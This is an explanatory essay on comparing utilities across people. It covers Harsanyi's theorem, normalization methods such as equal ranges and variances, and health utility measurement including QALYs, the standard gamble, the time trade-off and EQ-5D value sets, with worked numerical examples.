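The option with the highest total depends on how each person's utilities are scaled, so the totals don't establish which option is best for the pair. Adding up the columns as they stand puts Y first. Halving all of Leo's utilities, to 0.15, 0.5 and 0, is a positive affine transformation, so the new numbers describe his choices equally well. With those numbers, X totals 1.15 and Y totals 0.9, which puts X first even though neither Mia's nor Leo's preferences have changed.

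To add Mia's and Leo's utilities, we need a common unit but not a common zero, since adding 5 to all of Leo's utilities would raise every total by 5 and leave the ranking unchanged. To rank X and Y, we need to know how Mia's gain from X, 0.6 of her units, compares with Leo's loss, 0.7 of his. X is better if one of Mia's units counts for more than 7/6 of Leo's, and Y is better if it counts for less. We can't learn this from their choices between gambles, because each person's indifferences give only ratios between that person's own utility differences. Robbins, who later admitted to comparing the gaps between his own preferences for painters, had argued in 1932 that nobody can compare two people's satisfactions.

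### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from the damage that the ordinalists had done. Their criticism had discredited the idea of social welfare as a sum of utilities, and the economist Abram Bergson had recommended replacing it with a function of any form, which people could choose according to their own values. Harsanyi argued that three conditions leave very little choice of form:

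1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the VNM axioms.
2. The overall ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are for everyone taken together, satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the Pareto condition.)

If all three hold, there are positive weights a₁, …, aₙ such that the overall ranking orders lotteries by the expected value of

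g(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x).

The holidays show why. By the second condition, the overall ranking has its own VNM utility function g, and we can set g(Z) = 0. We then look for a weight a for Mia and a weight b for Leo that reproduce the other two values:

a + 0.3b = g(X) and 0.4a + b = g(Y).

These equations always have exactly one solution. The same weights work for every lottery over X, Y and Z, because the expected values of g and of the weighted sum are averages with the same probabilities.

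The Pareto condition extends this to other options. Suppose a fourth holiday has a utility of 0.7 for Mia and 0.65 for Leo. A coin toss between X and Y has the same expected utilities, so Mia and Leo are both indifferent between the fourth holiday and the toss. The holiday and the toss must then be equally good overall, so the fourth holiday has the value 0.7a + 0.65b. If an option is too good or too bad to match any lottery over X, Y and Z, we can mix it with some of the three until the mixture matches a lottery over the others, and the same conclusion follows.

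The Pareto condition also implies that both weights are positive. For Leo, X is exactly as good as a 0.3 chance of Y with Z otherwise. Mia prefers X, since the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.12 for her. X must therefore be better overall. Leo's contribution is the same for both options, so Mia's weight must be positive. Comparing Y with a 0.4 chance of X shows in the same way that Leo's weight is positive.

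The theorem doesn't determine the sizes of the weights. Someone who judges X and Y equally good overall gives Mia's unit 7/6 the weight of Leo's, and someone who judges Y better gives it less than that. We can always choose the two units so that both weights equal 1, which is how Harsanyi got a plain sum. But we need the overall ranking to find those units, so we can't use the plain sum to decide how to rank the holidays.

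Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society. When she imagines being Mia or Leo, she adopts that person's preferences between lotteries. If she also satisfies the VNM axioms, she ranks the holidays by an average of one utility function for Mia and one for Leo. The exchange rate between these functions comes from her own preferences, for instance from whether she prefers an even chance of being Mia or Leo on holiday X to the same chance on holiday Y. John Rawls later used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice*, but his chooser looks only at how well off the worst-off person would be. *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) also starts from a single ranking that includes comparisons between people, and proves that it determines the overall ranking, even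 without the full expected utility axioms.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to Harsanyi's applying the independence axiom to the overall ranking. If Mia and Leo have equal claims to an indivisible prize, giving it to her may be as good as giving it to him, yet a coin toss may seem better than either because it gives both a chance. Independence rules this out, because it implies that a lottery between two equally good options is no better than either. One could reply, as with Maurice and his journeys, that winning by a fair toss is a different outcome from winning without one. Others doubt that Harsanyi's Pareto condition should cover lotteries when people's preferences between them rest on mistaken factual beliefs.

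### Whether the sum is a sum of well-being

Utilitarianism, in its usual form, ranks options by total well-being. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's theorem concerns totals of VNM utility, which need not measure well-being. Suppose that Mia's and Leo's well-being can be compared, that each person's VNM utility is the square root of their well-being, and that the overall ranking gives both utilities equal weight. One option gives each of them a well-being of 0.25. Another gives Mia 0 and Leo 0.81. The utilities add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the equal option and 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 for the unequal one, so the equal option ranks higher. But total well-being is 0.5 in the equal option and 0.81 in the unequal one, so the ranking isn't utilitarian even though it meets all of Harsanyi's conditions.

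Weymark (1991) developed this objection formally in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. It repeats the 1950s point about u and v, with well-being in place of strength of preference. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen eventually came to see one of Harsanyi's theorems as "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense" and the other as mainly a mathematical representation result. They add that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept this verdict without looking into it further, while those who used utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it.

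Harsanyi answered his critics but did not satisfy them. He saw no point in refusing to call people's VNM utilities measures of welfare if we use them to represent people's interests whenever we evaluate a policy, and he described Sen's alternative as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen, in an imaginary dialogue, had a character explain that his welfare numbers came from introspection and that nobody could expect to infer them from behaviour. The two talked past each other because Harsanyi wanted a procedure for obtaining the numbers and Sen thought he could do without one.

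The philosopher John Broome gave a better reason for taking u as a measure of good. He doubts that we have a clear intuitive idea of *how much* better one thing is than another, as opposed to whether it is better, so he tries to make the quantity precise by looking at how we weigh goods against each other. Differences in u, multiplied by the probabilities, determine when a possible gain outweighs a possible loss for an agent considering a gamble. By Harsanyi's theorem, once we have the weights, differences in the same function also determine when a gain to one person outweighs a loss to another. If the same numbers are used for weighing in both cases, it seems natural to say that they measure how much good is at stake. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that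 he and Sen had missed, but he did not think it settled the normative question.

Greaves (2017), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by asking what the word "well-being" referred to before decision theory existed. She compares it with "twice as big". Suppose someone moving cubic packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. Ordinary usage settles which of two cubes is bigger, but not which of these meanings "twice as big" has, so the question has no answer until someone makes it more precise.

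Greaves suggests that talk of well-being also had not picked out exactly one scale, though everyone could agree that one life was better than another for the person living it, and that $100 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If so, there was no definite quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with VNM utility. He chose one acceptable way of making "well-being" precise and then proved, given his conditions, that utilitarianism is true in that sense. Physicists made a similar choice when they decided whether "mass" would mean rest mass or relativistic mass.

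Greaves also looks for a rival scale that doesn't depend on gambles and finds only three candidates. We could count the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, assuming that well-being is happiness and that there are finitely many steps. We could use a quantity in the brain, such as a firing rate, if it turned out to determine happiness. Or we could split a life into dimensions such as health and housing and add up a score for each, but only if the value of one didn't depend on the others, which is implausible for health and housing. Greaves argues that the first two scales might fit badly with what we care about. For example, two pairs of states might seem about equally far apart, yet the pair higher up the scale could have many more steps of happiness between them. A scale built from rankings of lotteries at least has some connection with how much an outcome matters.

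This is a strong answer to the charge that Harsanyi overlooked a fact. It is a weaker reason for adopting his scale, since the usage that permits his scale may permit others, and Greaves calls her conclusion about usage tentative. The choice of scale also affects which views we can state. In the example with square roots, one person could say that the equal option is better because benefits to the worse off count for more. On Harsanyi's scale, we would have to say that the equal option is better because it contains more well-being. Greaves regards this kind of difference as verbal. People who think they can tell how large a benefit is without considering gambles will disagree.

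Greaves accepts a different criticism, that Harsanyi established at most *weighted* utilitarianism. Even if u measures each person's well-being perfectly, apart from the choice of zero and unit, the weights could still favour Mia over Leo. Weighting them equally requires comparing their units, and none of Harsanyi's three conditions provides a way to do that.

Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, argues that no scale for well-being is special and that a sound moral rule can't depend on the scale we use, just as the laws of physics don't depend on whether we measure in metres or feet. If so, choosing a unit for well-being is not a moral decision. But he thinks theorists of social welfare have drawn overly strict conclusions from this. Suppose a rule adds up √(w + 1) over all people, where w is a person's well-being. If two people have 0 and 8, the total is 1 + 3 = 4, and if both have 3,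 it is 2 + 2 = 4, so the distributions are equally good. If we halve the unit, all the well-being numbers double. The totals are then about 5.12 and 5.29, so the equal distribution is better.

One response is to reject any rule that behaves like this. Nebel instead treats well-being as an amount with a unit, like 3 metres, not as a bare number. The 1 in the rule is then also an amount, 1 util, which becomes 2 in the smaller unit. With √(w + 2), both totals are about 5.66, so they tie again. We can therefore change the unit for everyone at once without changing any moral verdict. But halving only Leo's numbers, as we did with the holidays, can change the verdict, because it halves his weight relative to Mia's.

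### Giving everyone the same range

Zero-one normalization assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome in a set and 1 to their best. The mathematician John Isbell proposed a rule of this kind in 1959 for comparing the utilities of players in games. Economists use the term "relative utilitarianism" for adding the normalized utilities across people. The table for Mia and Leo follows the rule, since Z, the worst holiday for both, has utility 0 and each person's best holiday has utility 1.

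Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, express the rule as an exchange of probabilities. Suppose a planner moves one percentage point of probability from Mia's worst option to her best. The exchange rate is the number of points the planner can then move from Leo's best option to his worst before the change stops being an improvement overall. Under relative utilitarianism, this rate is always one. Börgers and Choo state three axioms for such exchange rates and prove that only relative utilitarianism satisfies them together with Harsanyi's Pareto condition. Karni and Weymark reach the same rule by adding a condition of impartiality to Harsanyi's. The added condition applies when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

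But equal ranges may not be fair. Suppose Mia and Leo must both have tea or both have coffee. Mia is allergic to coffee, while Leo slightly prefers it. Tea scores 1 for Mia and 0 for Leo, and coffee scores the reverse, so the totals are equal. The rule therefore gives his mild preference as much weight as her allergy.

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, used the rule's unfairness to attack the theory that well-being consists in the satisfaction of preferences. On that theory, someone is doing well to the extent that the world is as she prefers it, whatever she feels about it. Hausman argued that zero-one normalization is the only way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied, and that the resulting comparisons are ethically unacceptable. He held that a theory of well-being ought to permit acceptable comparisons, so he concluded that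 well-being must be something else. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replied that he had failed to show that zero-one normalization is the only way, and that his demand on theories of well-being, if correct, would also undermine other plausible theories. Her doubt that it is the only way seems justified. The range is one of many properties of a person's utilities, and Sen had already pointed out in 1970 that one could instead set the worst option to 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1.

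### A reversal caused by an option nobody wants

Suppose the travel agent replaces holiday Z with W. Mia finds W as bad as Z, but Leo dreads it. On his old scale W has a utility of −6, so he would find Z as good as a gamble with a 6/7 chance of Y and a 1/7 chance of W.

W is now Leo's worst option, so it gets the value 0, and Y keeps the value 1. On his old scale, Y is 7 above W and X is 6.3 above W, so the new utility of X is 6.3/7 = 0.9.

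| | X | Y | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Leo | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0 |

Y won by 1.4 to 1.3 with Z on the list, but X wins by 1.9 to 1.4 with W on it. Nobody's view of X and Y has changed, and nobody would choose either Z or W. Leo's loss from X has fallen from 0.7 of his range to 0.1 because W widened the range, while Mia's gain is still 0.6 of hers.

This makes the rule easy to exploit. Mia wants X, so she has a reason to ask the agent for a holiday that Leo can't stand. Leo can pretend he finds W no worse than Z, in which case his reported utility for X falls back to 0.3 and Y wins again.

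The independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1951, rules out such reversals. It requires the overall ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. (It is different from the independence axiom of expected utility theory.) This plausible-sounding condition removes all information about the sizes of preferences. If we look only at X and Y, we can assign 0 to the option each person likes less and 1 to the other. That leaves no ratio of differences to compare, so we can only count how many people prefer each option.

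Counting votes between pairs of options can produce a cycle. The following ten-voter example restates one from Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Four voters rank C above B and B above A, three rank A above C and C above B, and three rank B above A and A above C. B beats A by seven votes to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four. Zero-one normalization gives the same results if we apply it to each pair separately, and so does any other rule that sets the units from the two options being compared and treats everyone alike.

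In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) give up part of Arrow's condition. They open by quoting an argument that the condition must fail if comparisons between people have to be based on their preferences. To find out whether Mia prefers X to Y more strongly than Leo prefers Y to X, we have to look at how both compare X and Y with other things. They weaken Arrow's axioms, mainly by allowing the overall ranking to respond to changes in the intensity of people's preferences, and prove that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened axioms.

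Their weaker form of independence still prevents options that add nothing new from changing the ranking. Adding a holiday that both Mia and Leo find as good as a coin toss between X and Z would not change either range. Adding W does change Leo's range, because he finds it worse than every lottery over X, Y and Z. The theorem explains why one might tolerate the reversal, but a person who finds it unacceptable can reasonably take it as evidence against the axioms.

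### Equalizing the variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would replace the range with the variance, the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. They mainly consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh the theories against each other, a problem with the same mathematical form as comparing utilities across people. They aim to give each person or theory an "equal say".

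They reject Sen's alternative because it gives mirror-image preferences different weights. Suppose Leo finds nine of ten options equally good and one terrible, while Mia finds nine equally bad and one wonderful. If each person's worst option is set to 0 and their utilities must add up to 1, Leo's terrible option is 1/9 below the rest and Mia's wonderful one is 1 above the rest, so her preference gets nine times the weight of his.

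Zero-one normalization treats these two people alike, but it has a different bias, in favor of anyone who sorts the options into two classes. Their example is Sophie, who has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best of those outcomes to the worst is on the utilitarian one, so Sophie shouldn't lie. This would be true even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

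Cotton-Barratt and colleagues offer two general arguments for the variance. One starts from a person who is indifferent between all options and so has no influence on the result. We can treat anyone's utilities as a point with one coordinate for each option, and measure its distance from the nearest point of complete indifference. The ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so equal distances mean equal variances. If we instead measure distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate, we get half the range, and the same argument supports zero-one normalization. They admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right one.

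Their other argument uses voting power. Suppose we give Mia's preferences a tiny bit more weight. The chance that this changes the decision from Y to X is proportional to the difference in her utility between X and Y. If it does, she gains that same difference. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and averaging these squares over all pairs of options leads to the variance. If we counted only her chance of changing the decision, we would have to equalize the average absolute difference instead.

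Measuring gains and losses in standard deviations still allows the reversal. With X, Y and Z on the list, the standard deviations are 0.41 for Mia and 0.42 for Leo. Mia's gain from X is then 1.46 standard deviations and Leo's loss is 1.67, so Y wins. With W in place of Z, Leo's standard deviation on his old scale rises to 3.15 and his loss shrinks to 0.22 standard deviations, so X wins.

Using the variance also creates a new problem, because the variance can change when an option is listed twice. Suppose the agent lists X, Y and Z, but Y appears twice under different names. If each entry counts once, Mia's gain from X is now 1.68 standard deviations and Leo's loss is 1.60, so X wins only because Y has a duplicate. Duplicates don't affect the range. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a forum post on such methods, includes indifference to clones among the conditions it tests. To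 avoid the problem, anyone using the variance has to decide how much weight to give each option, and two names for one holiday should presumably share the weight of one.

### Ways to avoid the reversal

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend applying their method to all the options someone might ever face, not just the current list. If X, Y, Z and W are the only options, Leo's utilities keep the same unit whichever three are on offer. X then beats Y in both our cases, whether we equalize ranges or variances. Using the wider set also allows some decisions to matter more to one person than to another, so Leo's mild preference for coffee need not count as much as Mia's allergy.

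The drawback is that we need to know a great deal about options nobody is considering. To calculate the variance, we also need to weight each option, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the probabilities that a decision maker would assign before having any evidence. They grant that people will often have little idea where an option stands on such a scale, but reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not how to make it. Discovering an unforeseen outcome that Leo dreads even more than W would still reduce his say in everything else.

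We can also fix the weights once and keep them when the options change. In the first table, Mia's and Leo's units counted equally. One of Leo's new units equals seven of his old ones, so to keep that weighting we multiply his new utilities by 7. X then gets 1 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.3 and Y gets 0.4 + 7 = 7.4, so Y wins by 0.1, as before. The weights in Harsanyi's theorem stay fixed in this way because they belong to one overall ranking of all lotteries. But someone has to supply them, since they can't be inferred from people's own choices between gambles.

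Stuart Armstrong worked on these methods with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. In his post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he writes that no rule for calculating the weights from people's utility functions can both respect unanimous preferences and be independent of irrelevant alternatives, unless it lets one person dictate the result. He adds that only such a dictatorship is immune to lying. These limits also apply to the rules from bargaining theory, which consider everyone's utilities together.

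We could instead take the unit from outside the options on offer. Health economists do this by giving everyone the same two reference outcomes, death and full health, and assuming that the distance between them counts equally for everyone. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice, an idea he takes from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Neither unit would change if the travel agent replaced Z with W. But using Ng's unit means treating a just noticeable increase as equally important for everyone, so a person who notices finer differences would have more units between misery and bliss than someone who notices only large ones.

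## Health utilities: death as 0 and full health as 1, 1972 onward

A health service that has to choose between hip replacements and heart surgery must compare benefits to different patients. The patients' choices between gambles don't show how to convert one patient's utility into another's. Health economists use the same scale for everyone, with being dead at 0 and full health at 1, whatever treatments are on offer.

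George Torrance of McMaster University issued an early report on health utilities, *A generalized cost-effectiveness model for the evaluation of health programs*, in 1970. *A Utility Maximization Model for Evaluation of Health Care Programs* (Torrance, Thomas and Sackett, 1972) then described a health utility scale and the instruments for measuring utilities on it. Planners who know how each programme will change people's health can use the scale to add up the gains and rank programmes by health gained relative to cost.

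Economists now add up the gains in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. Someone who spends T₁ years in a state with utility H₁ and then T₂ years in a state with utility H₂ has

H₁T₁ + H₂T₂ QALYs.

Four years at 0.85 followed by six years at 0.5 make 3.4 + 3 = 6.4 QALYs. This formula assumes more than the VNM axioms do, namely that every year adds the same amount and that the value of a state doesn't depend on how long it lasts. It therefore misdescribes anyone who could put up with severe pain for a month but not for ten years.

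### The standard gamble on a state of health

Suppose Nora has arthritis. An interviewer asks her to choose between living with it for ten years and a treatment that gives her ten years in full health with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. She takes the treatment at p = 0.99 and refuses it at p = 0.6. If she is indifferent at p = 0.85, her utility for arthritis is 0.85. Ten years with arthritis are then worth 8.5 QALYs, and a cure would add 1.5.

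Researchers still use this method. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, from 2025, used it to value descriptions of health states involving seizures in glioma, a type of brain tumour. The researchers preferred it to asking about length of life because the seizures are short and intermittent, and they thought people could consider a risk more easily than the loss of some days of life.

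The method works poorly for mild conditions. Someone who won't accept any risk of death to cure her hay fever gets a utility of 1 for it, even though she would rather not have it. Like the person who wouldn't risk food poisoning for cake, she violates the continuity axiom.

### States worse than death

Some people consider certain health states worse than death. For such a state, the interviewer describes a gamble with probability q of full health and 1 − q of the bad state, and asks what q would make the gamble as good as dying at once. The utility of the state is then −q/(1−q), by the same calculation that gave Anna's food poisoning a utility of −9.

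Utilities on this scale can't rise above 1 if nothing is better than full health, but they have no lower limit. Suppose nine people give a state the value 0.5, and a tenth would risk it to avoid certain death only if the chance of full health were at least 95%. The tenth person's value is −19, and the average for the group is (4.5 − 19)/10 = −1.45. The average is well below 0, the value of death, although nine of the ten people consider the state better than death.

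Analysts often replace −q/(1−q) with −q, which turns −19 into −0.95 and the average into about 0.36. They can also raise all values below −1 to −1, which gives an average of 0.35. Both remedies limit any one person's influence on the average, which is a defensible aim, but they don't improve the measurement, because the new numbers are no longer VNM utilities. If the tenth person's utility for the state were −0.95, he would accept the gamble at any chance of full health above about 49%, but he said he needed 95%. The remedies also change only values below zero, so they alter the ratios between differences above zero and differences below it.

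### Trading years of life

The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The interviewer asks Nora how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with arthritis. If she says seven, her utility for arthritis is 7/10 = 0.7.

Nora's standard gamble gave 0.85 and her time trade-off gave 0.70, a difference that can change a decision. Suppose one programme restores 100 people like Nora to full health for ten years, and another gives twenty people ten extra years in full health. The second programme yields 200 QALYs by either method. The first yields 150 if we use the gamble and 300 if we use the time trade-off, so if the programmes cost the same, which one ranks first depends on the method.

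Nora's numbers are invented, but they differ in the usual direction. *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities* (Bleichrodt, 2002) cites six studies published between 1976 and 1998 in which the two methods gave systematically different results. The standard gamble usually gave higher values.

The traditional explanation was that people do not value every year equally. Write the utility of spending T years in state Q as H(Q)·G(T), where G gives the value of the duration. In the standard gamble, both arthritis and full health last ten years, so G(10) cancels and H(Q) = p. In the time trade-off, Nora's answer means that

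H(Q)·G(10) = G(7), so H(Q) = G(7)/G(10).

This is 0.7 only if G is proportional to time. If earlier years matter more to her, with G(T) = √T for example, the utility of arthritis is √0.7, or about 0.84. That is close to the value from the gamble, and on this account the time trade-off needs correcting rather than the gamble.

Bleichrodt considered this explanation incomplete because several studies had found that time trade-off values agreed better with people's preferences for health than standard gamble values did. If the explanation were complete, the standard gamble, which makes no assumption about G, would represent those preferences at least as well as the time trade-off. He therefore examined three other reasons why people's answers depart from expected utility.

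Probability weighting affects only the gamble. People tend to give too little weight to probabilities above about 0.35, and most answers to standard gambles are well above that. With the typical weights from the 1992 formula, Nora's 0.85 would correspond to a utility of about 0.65.

Loss aversion raises both numbers. If Nora thinks of ten years with arthritis as what she already has, losing some of those years matters more to her than gaining better health, so she gives up fewer of them. In the gamble, she asks for better odds, as Hershey and Schoemaker suggested people do with money.

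The other cause Bleichrodt gives is scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to whatever the answer is stated in. Someone who answers in years pays more attention to years and gives up fewer of them. Someone who answers in probabilities could focus on the certainty of arthritis, the chance of a cure or the chance of death, and the effect depends on which of these they focus on.

| Cause | Effect on the standard gamble value | Effect on the time trade-off value |
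|---|---|---|
| Earlier years matter more | None | Lowers it |
| Probability weighting | Usually raises it | None |
| Loss aversion | Raises it | Raises it |
| Scale compatibility | Either direction | Raises it |

The errors in the time trade-off can therefore partly cancel, while those in the gamble mostly add up. Bleichrodt and Magnus Johannesson found in 1997 that time trade-off values agreed best with people's preferences when calculated as if all years were equally valuable. This suggests that correcting only for the value of earlier years could make the results worse. Bleichrodt called the conclusion tentative and warned that individuals can deviate from the average pattern. *Correcting Biases in Standard Gamble and Time Tradeoff Utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004) applied corrections for all four causes to values that 45 healthy people gave to six states of rheumatoid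 arthritis.

Some economists had defended the standard gamble by arguing that expected utility is still the best theory of how people *should* choose. Bleichrodt agreed that the theory should guide which programmes to fund, but replied that finding people's utilities is a descriptive task. If biases distort the answers, applying expected utility to them can still lead to funding the wrong programme. This argument seems right, and it applies to any method of measuring utilities.

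Bleichrodt assumes that the same utility function determines both answers. Ann, who was cautious about gambles, could answer the two methods differently without making a mistake. If her strength of preference for a state is 0.7 and she averages square roots, she asks for a 0.84 chance of full health. Bleichrodt cites experiments that support a single function, but the gap between the two methods can't settle whether there is one, because caution like Ann's would also produce that gap.

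### Replacing death with a milder state

We can test the standard gamble by changing its reference outcomes, as Friedman and Savage proposed for money. Suppose Nora gives ten years confined to bed a utility of 0.5 in the usual gamble. The interviewer then asks what chance of full health, with confinement to bed otherwise, would be as good as arthritis. Her earlier answers predict

(0.85 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7.

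In *The Measurement of Patients' Values in Medicine* (1982), Llewellyn-Thomas, Sutherland and colleagues had 64 patients value a set of health states, first in gambles between perfect health and death, and then in gambles with other health states as the outcomes. The values changed significantly, and the researchers concluded that the standard gamble was internally inconsistent, which they saw as a major limitation on its use in medicine. Bleichrodt cites two later studies, from 1995 and 2001, that also found violations of expected utility in people's choices about health.

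The size and direction of the change depend on its cause. If Nora weights probabilities by the 1992 formula, she will answer about 0.46 instead of 0.7. To return to the usual scale, the interviewer combines her two answers in a chained gamble. A 0.46 chance of full health and a 0.54 chance of confinement to bed have an expected utility of 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73, so the utility of arthritis drops from 0.85 to 0.73. If she doesn't weight probabilities but counts any loss from the sure outcome double, she will answer about 0.76, and the chained value will be 0.88, up from 0.85. Someone who does both could pass the test because the two errors cancel by chance.

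Chained gambles are still useful where the threat of death would be unrealistic or distressing. *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, a 2025 paper on types of breast reconstruction, describes interviews about nine outcomes. For each of the seven outcomes between a patient's best and worst, the interviewer offered her a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst, then lowered the chance of the best until she preferred the certain outcome. Because the patients were facing a potentially terminal diagnosis, the interviewer then repeated the questions with a chained gamble. But comparing such results with other treatments still requires placing the worst reconstruction on the scale from death to full health.

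### How a national value set is made

Health services usually have patients fill in a questionnaire and rarely ask them to gamble or trade years themselves. Analysts then look up the utility of the reported state in a value set, a table estimated from interviews with the general public. The EQ-5D-5L questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems or inability, so the questionnaire distinguishes 5⁵ = 3,125 states.

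Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, planned a new value set for the United Kingdom and chose the time trade-off. If a respondent considers a state better than being dead, the interviewer looks for the number of years in full health that is as good as ten years in that state. For a state worse than death, one option is ten years in full health followed by ten years in the state, and the other is a shorter life of x years in full health. If the two are equally good and every year counts equally,

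x = 10 + 10·u, so u = (x − 10)/10.

An answer of four years gives the state a value of −0.6, and the lowest possible answer, zero years, gives it −1. This limit depends on the number of healthy years the interviewer puts first; with twenty, it would be −2. The statistical analysis allows for the limit with a Tobit model, which treats a recorded −1 as a value that may be lower.

*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports the results of the interviews, which took place between January and September 2023. Each of the 1,200 adults in a representative sample valued ten of 102 selected states, mostly by video call. The researchers left out values that respondents flagged as ones they would reconsider. From the rest, they estimated how much each problem lowers utility at each level of severity, and used these deductions to calculate values for all 3,125 states. The worst state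 got −0.567, close to the −0.594 in the 1990s British value set for an older, three-level questionnaire. Researchers have used the time trade-off to value the five-level questionnaire in more than thirty countries.

Different interviews and models can give the same patient different values. An earlier value set for England, based on *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), combined time trade-offs from 996 people with choices between pairs of health states. Its worst state is valued at only −0.285. Reviewers commissioned by the government criticized it, partly because many answers clustered at easy values such as 0, 0.5 and 1. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) applied both sets to the same questionnaires from a national survey. The averages for all adults were almost identical, at 0.891 with the new set and 0.885 with the old one. For people who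 described their health as very bad, the averages were 0.243 with the new set and 0.313 with the old one. Cheng and colleagues point out that such differences don't show which set is more accurate, since there is no external standard to check either set against.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what treatments the health service in England should fund, adopted the new set on 27 August 2026. It had previously converted answers to the five-level questionnaire into values on the 1990s scale, which gave the same survey respondents an average of 0.833. Raising the value of a health state increases the measured benefit of extending life in that state and reduces the measured benefit of curing it. If the value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, an extra year in the state adds 0.6 QALYs instead of 0.5, but curing someone of it for a year adds 0.4 instead of 0.5. Lamb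 (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a post for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association, reports this general pattern from a review of 71 appraisals. NICE acknowledged that the change could leave some people with chronic and disabling conditions worse off.

### Counting everyone's interval the same

To average respondents' answers, researchers have to assume that the difference in utility between death and full health is the same for every respondent. Questions about trading years, like questions about gambles, only compare differences within one person's life, so the answers can't support this assumption. Cheng and colleagues mention recent critics who doubt that such interviews can justify comparing and adding benefits across people.

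The assumption also differs from zero-one normalization, because death need not be a person's worst outcome. If one respondent gives the worst state −1 and another gives it 0.5, their ranges are 2 and 0.5. The first respondent's answers about the states in between can therefore affect the average much more.

Calculating a programme's benefit requires a similar assumption about patients, that a rise from 0.2 to 0.4 for Nora counts as much as a rise from 0.7 to 0.9 for someone else. *Comparing increments in utility of health* notes that researchers normally value only the health states and then subtract one value from another, without asking people whether such gains are equal.

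One can defend the rule without claiming that everyone loses equally from death. A public health service could decide that a year in full health counts the same whoever receives it, much as each citizen has one vote however strongly she feels about an election. Nobody then gets priority for being richer or for insisting that life means more to him. This makes the rule a policy of equal treatment, so Robbins's doubt about comparing satisfactions is no objection to it. The policy is also easier to accept than equal ranges were for tea and coffee, because the difference between death and full health is rarely trivial for anyone.

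But the policy treats people equally only in the interval it fixes, from death to full health. Suppose Paul has a permanent disability and his health is valued at 0.6. Saving his life for ten years yields 6 QALYs, while saving someone in full health for ten years yields 10. We could give Paul's present health the value 1 instead, but then the scale could not show the benefit of curing his disability.

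## Measuring strength of preference without gambles, 1971–2025

We can't tell from the gap between standard gamble and time trade-off values whether caution about chance affects people's answers. To find out, we need a way to measure strength of preference without gambles. Alt described one in 1936, but few economists accepted people's reports about their own preferences as evidence. From the 1970s on, psychologists and decision analysts were more willing to ask people about them.

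### What a person must be able to judge

Suppose Eva has ranked four flats, A, B, C and D, from best to worst. To measure her strength of preference, we ask, for example, whether she prefers A to B by more than she prefers C to D. Four flats make six pairs, and she has to rank all six by how strongly she prefers the better flat to the worse one.

David Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky gave a standard set of conditions for such rankings in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (Gerasimou, 2019) discusses the main ones. Eva's ranking of the steps must be complete and transitive. If moving from B to A is a bigger improvement than moving from D to C, then moving from A to B must be a bigger loss than moving from C to D. Successive improvements must combine as Alt required. Finally, there must be enough outcomes to match steps exactly. If a step is larger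 than the one from C to B but smaller than the one from C to A, there must be an outcome F for which the step from C to F equals it.

Amounts of money can meet this last condition because we can adjust a sum until it fits. A short list of flats usually can't, since Gerasimou, citing Krantz and colleagues, notes that a finite list meets it only if all neighbouring outcomes are equally far apart.

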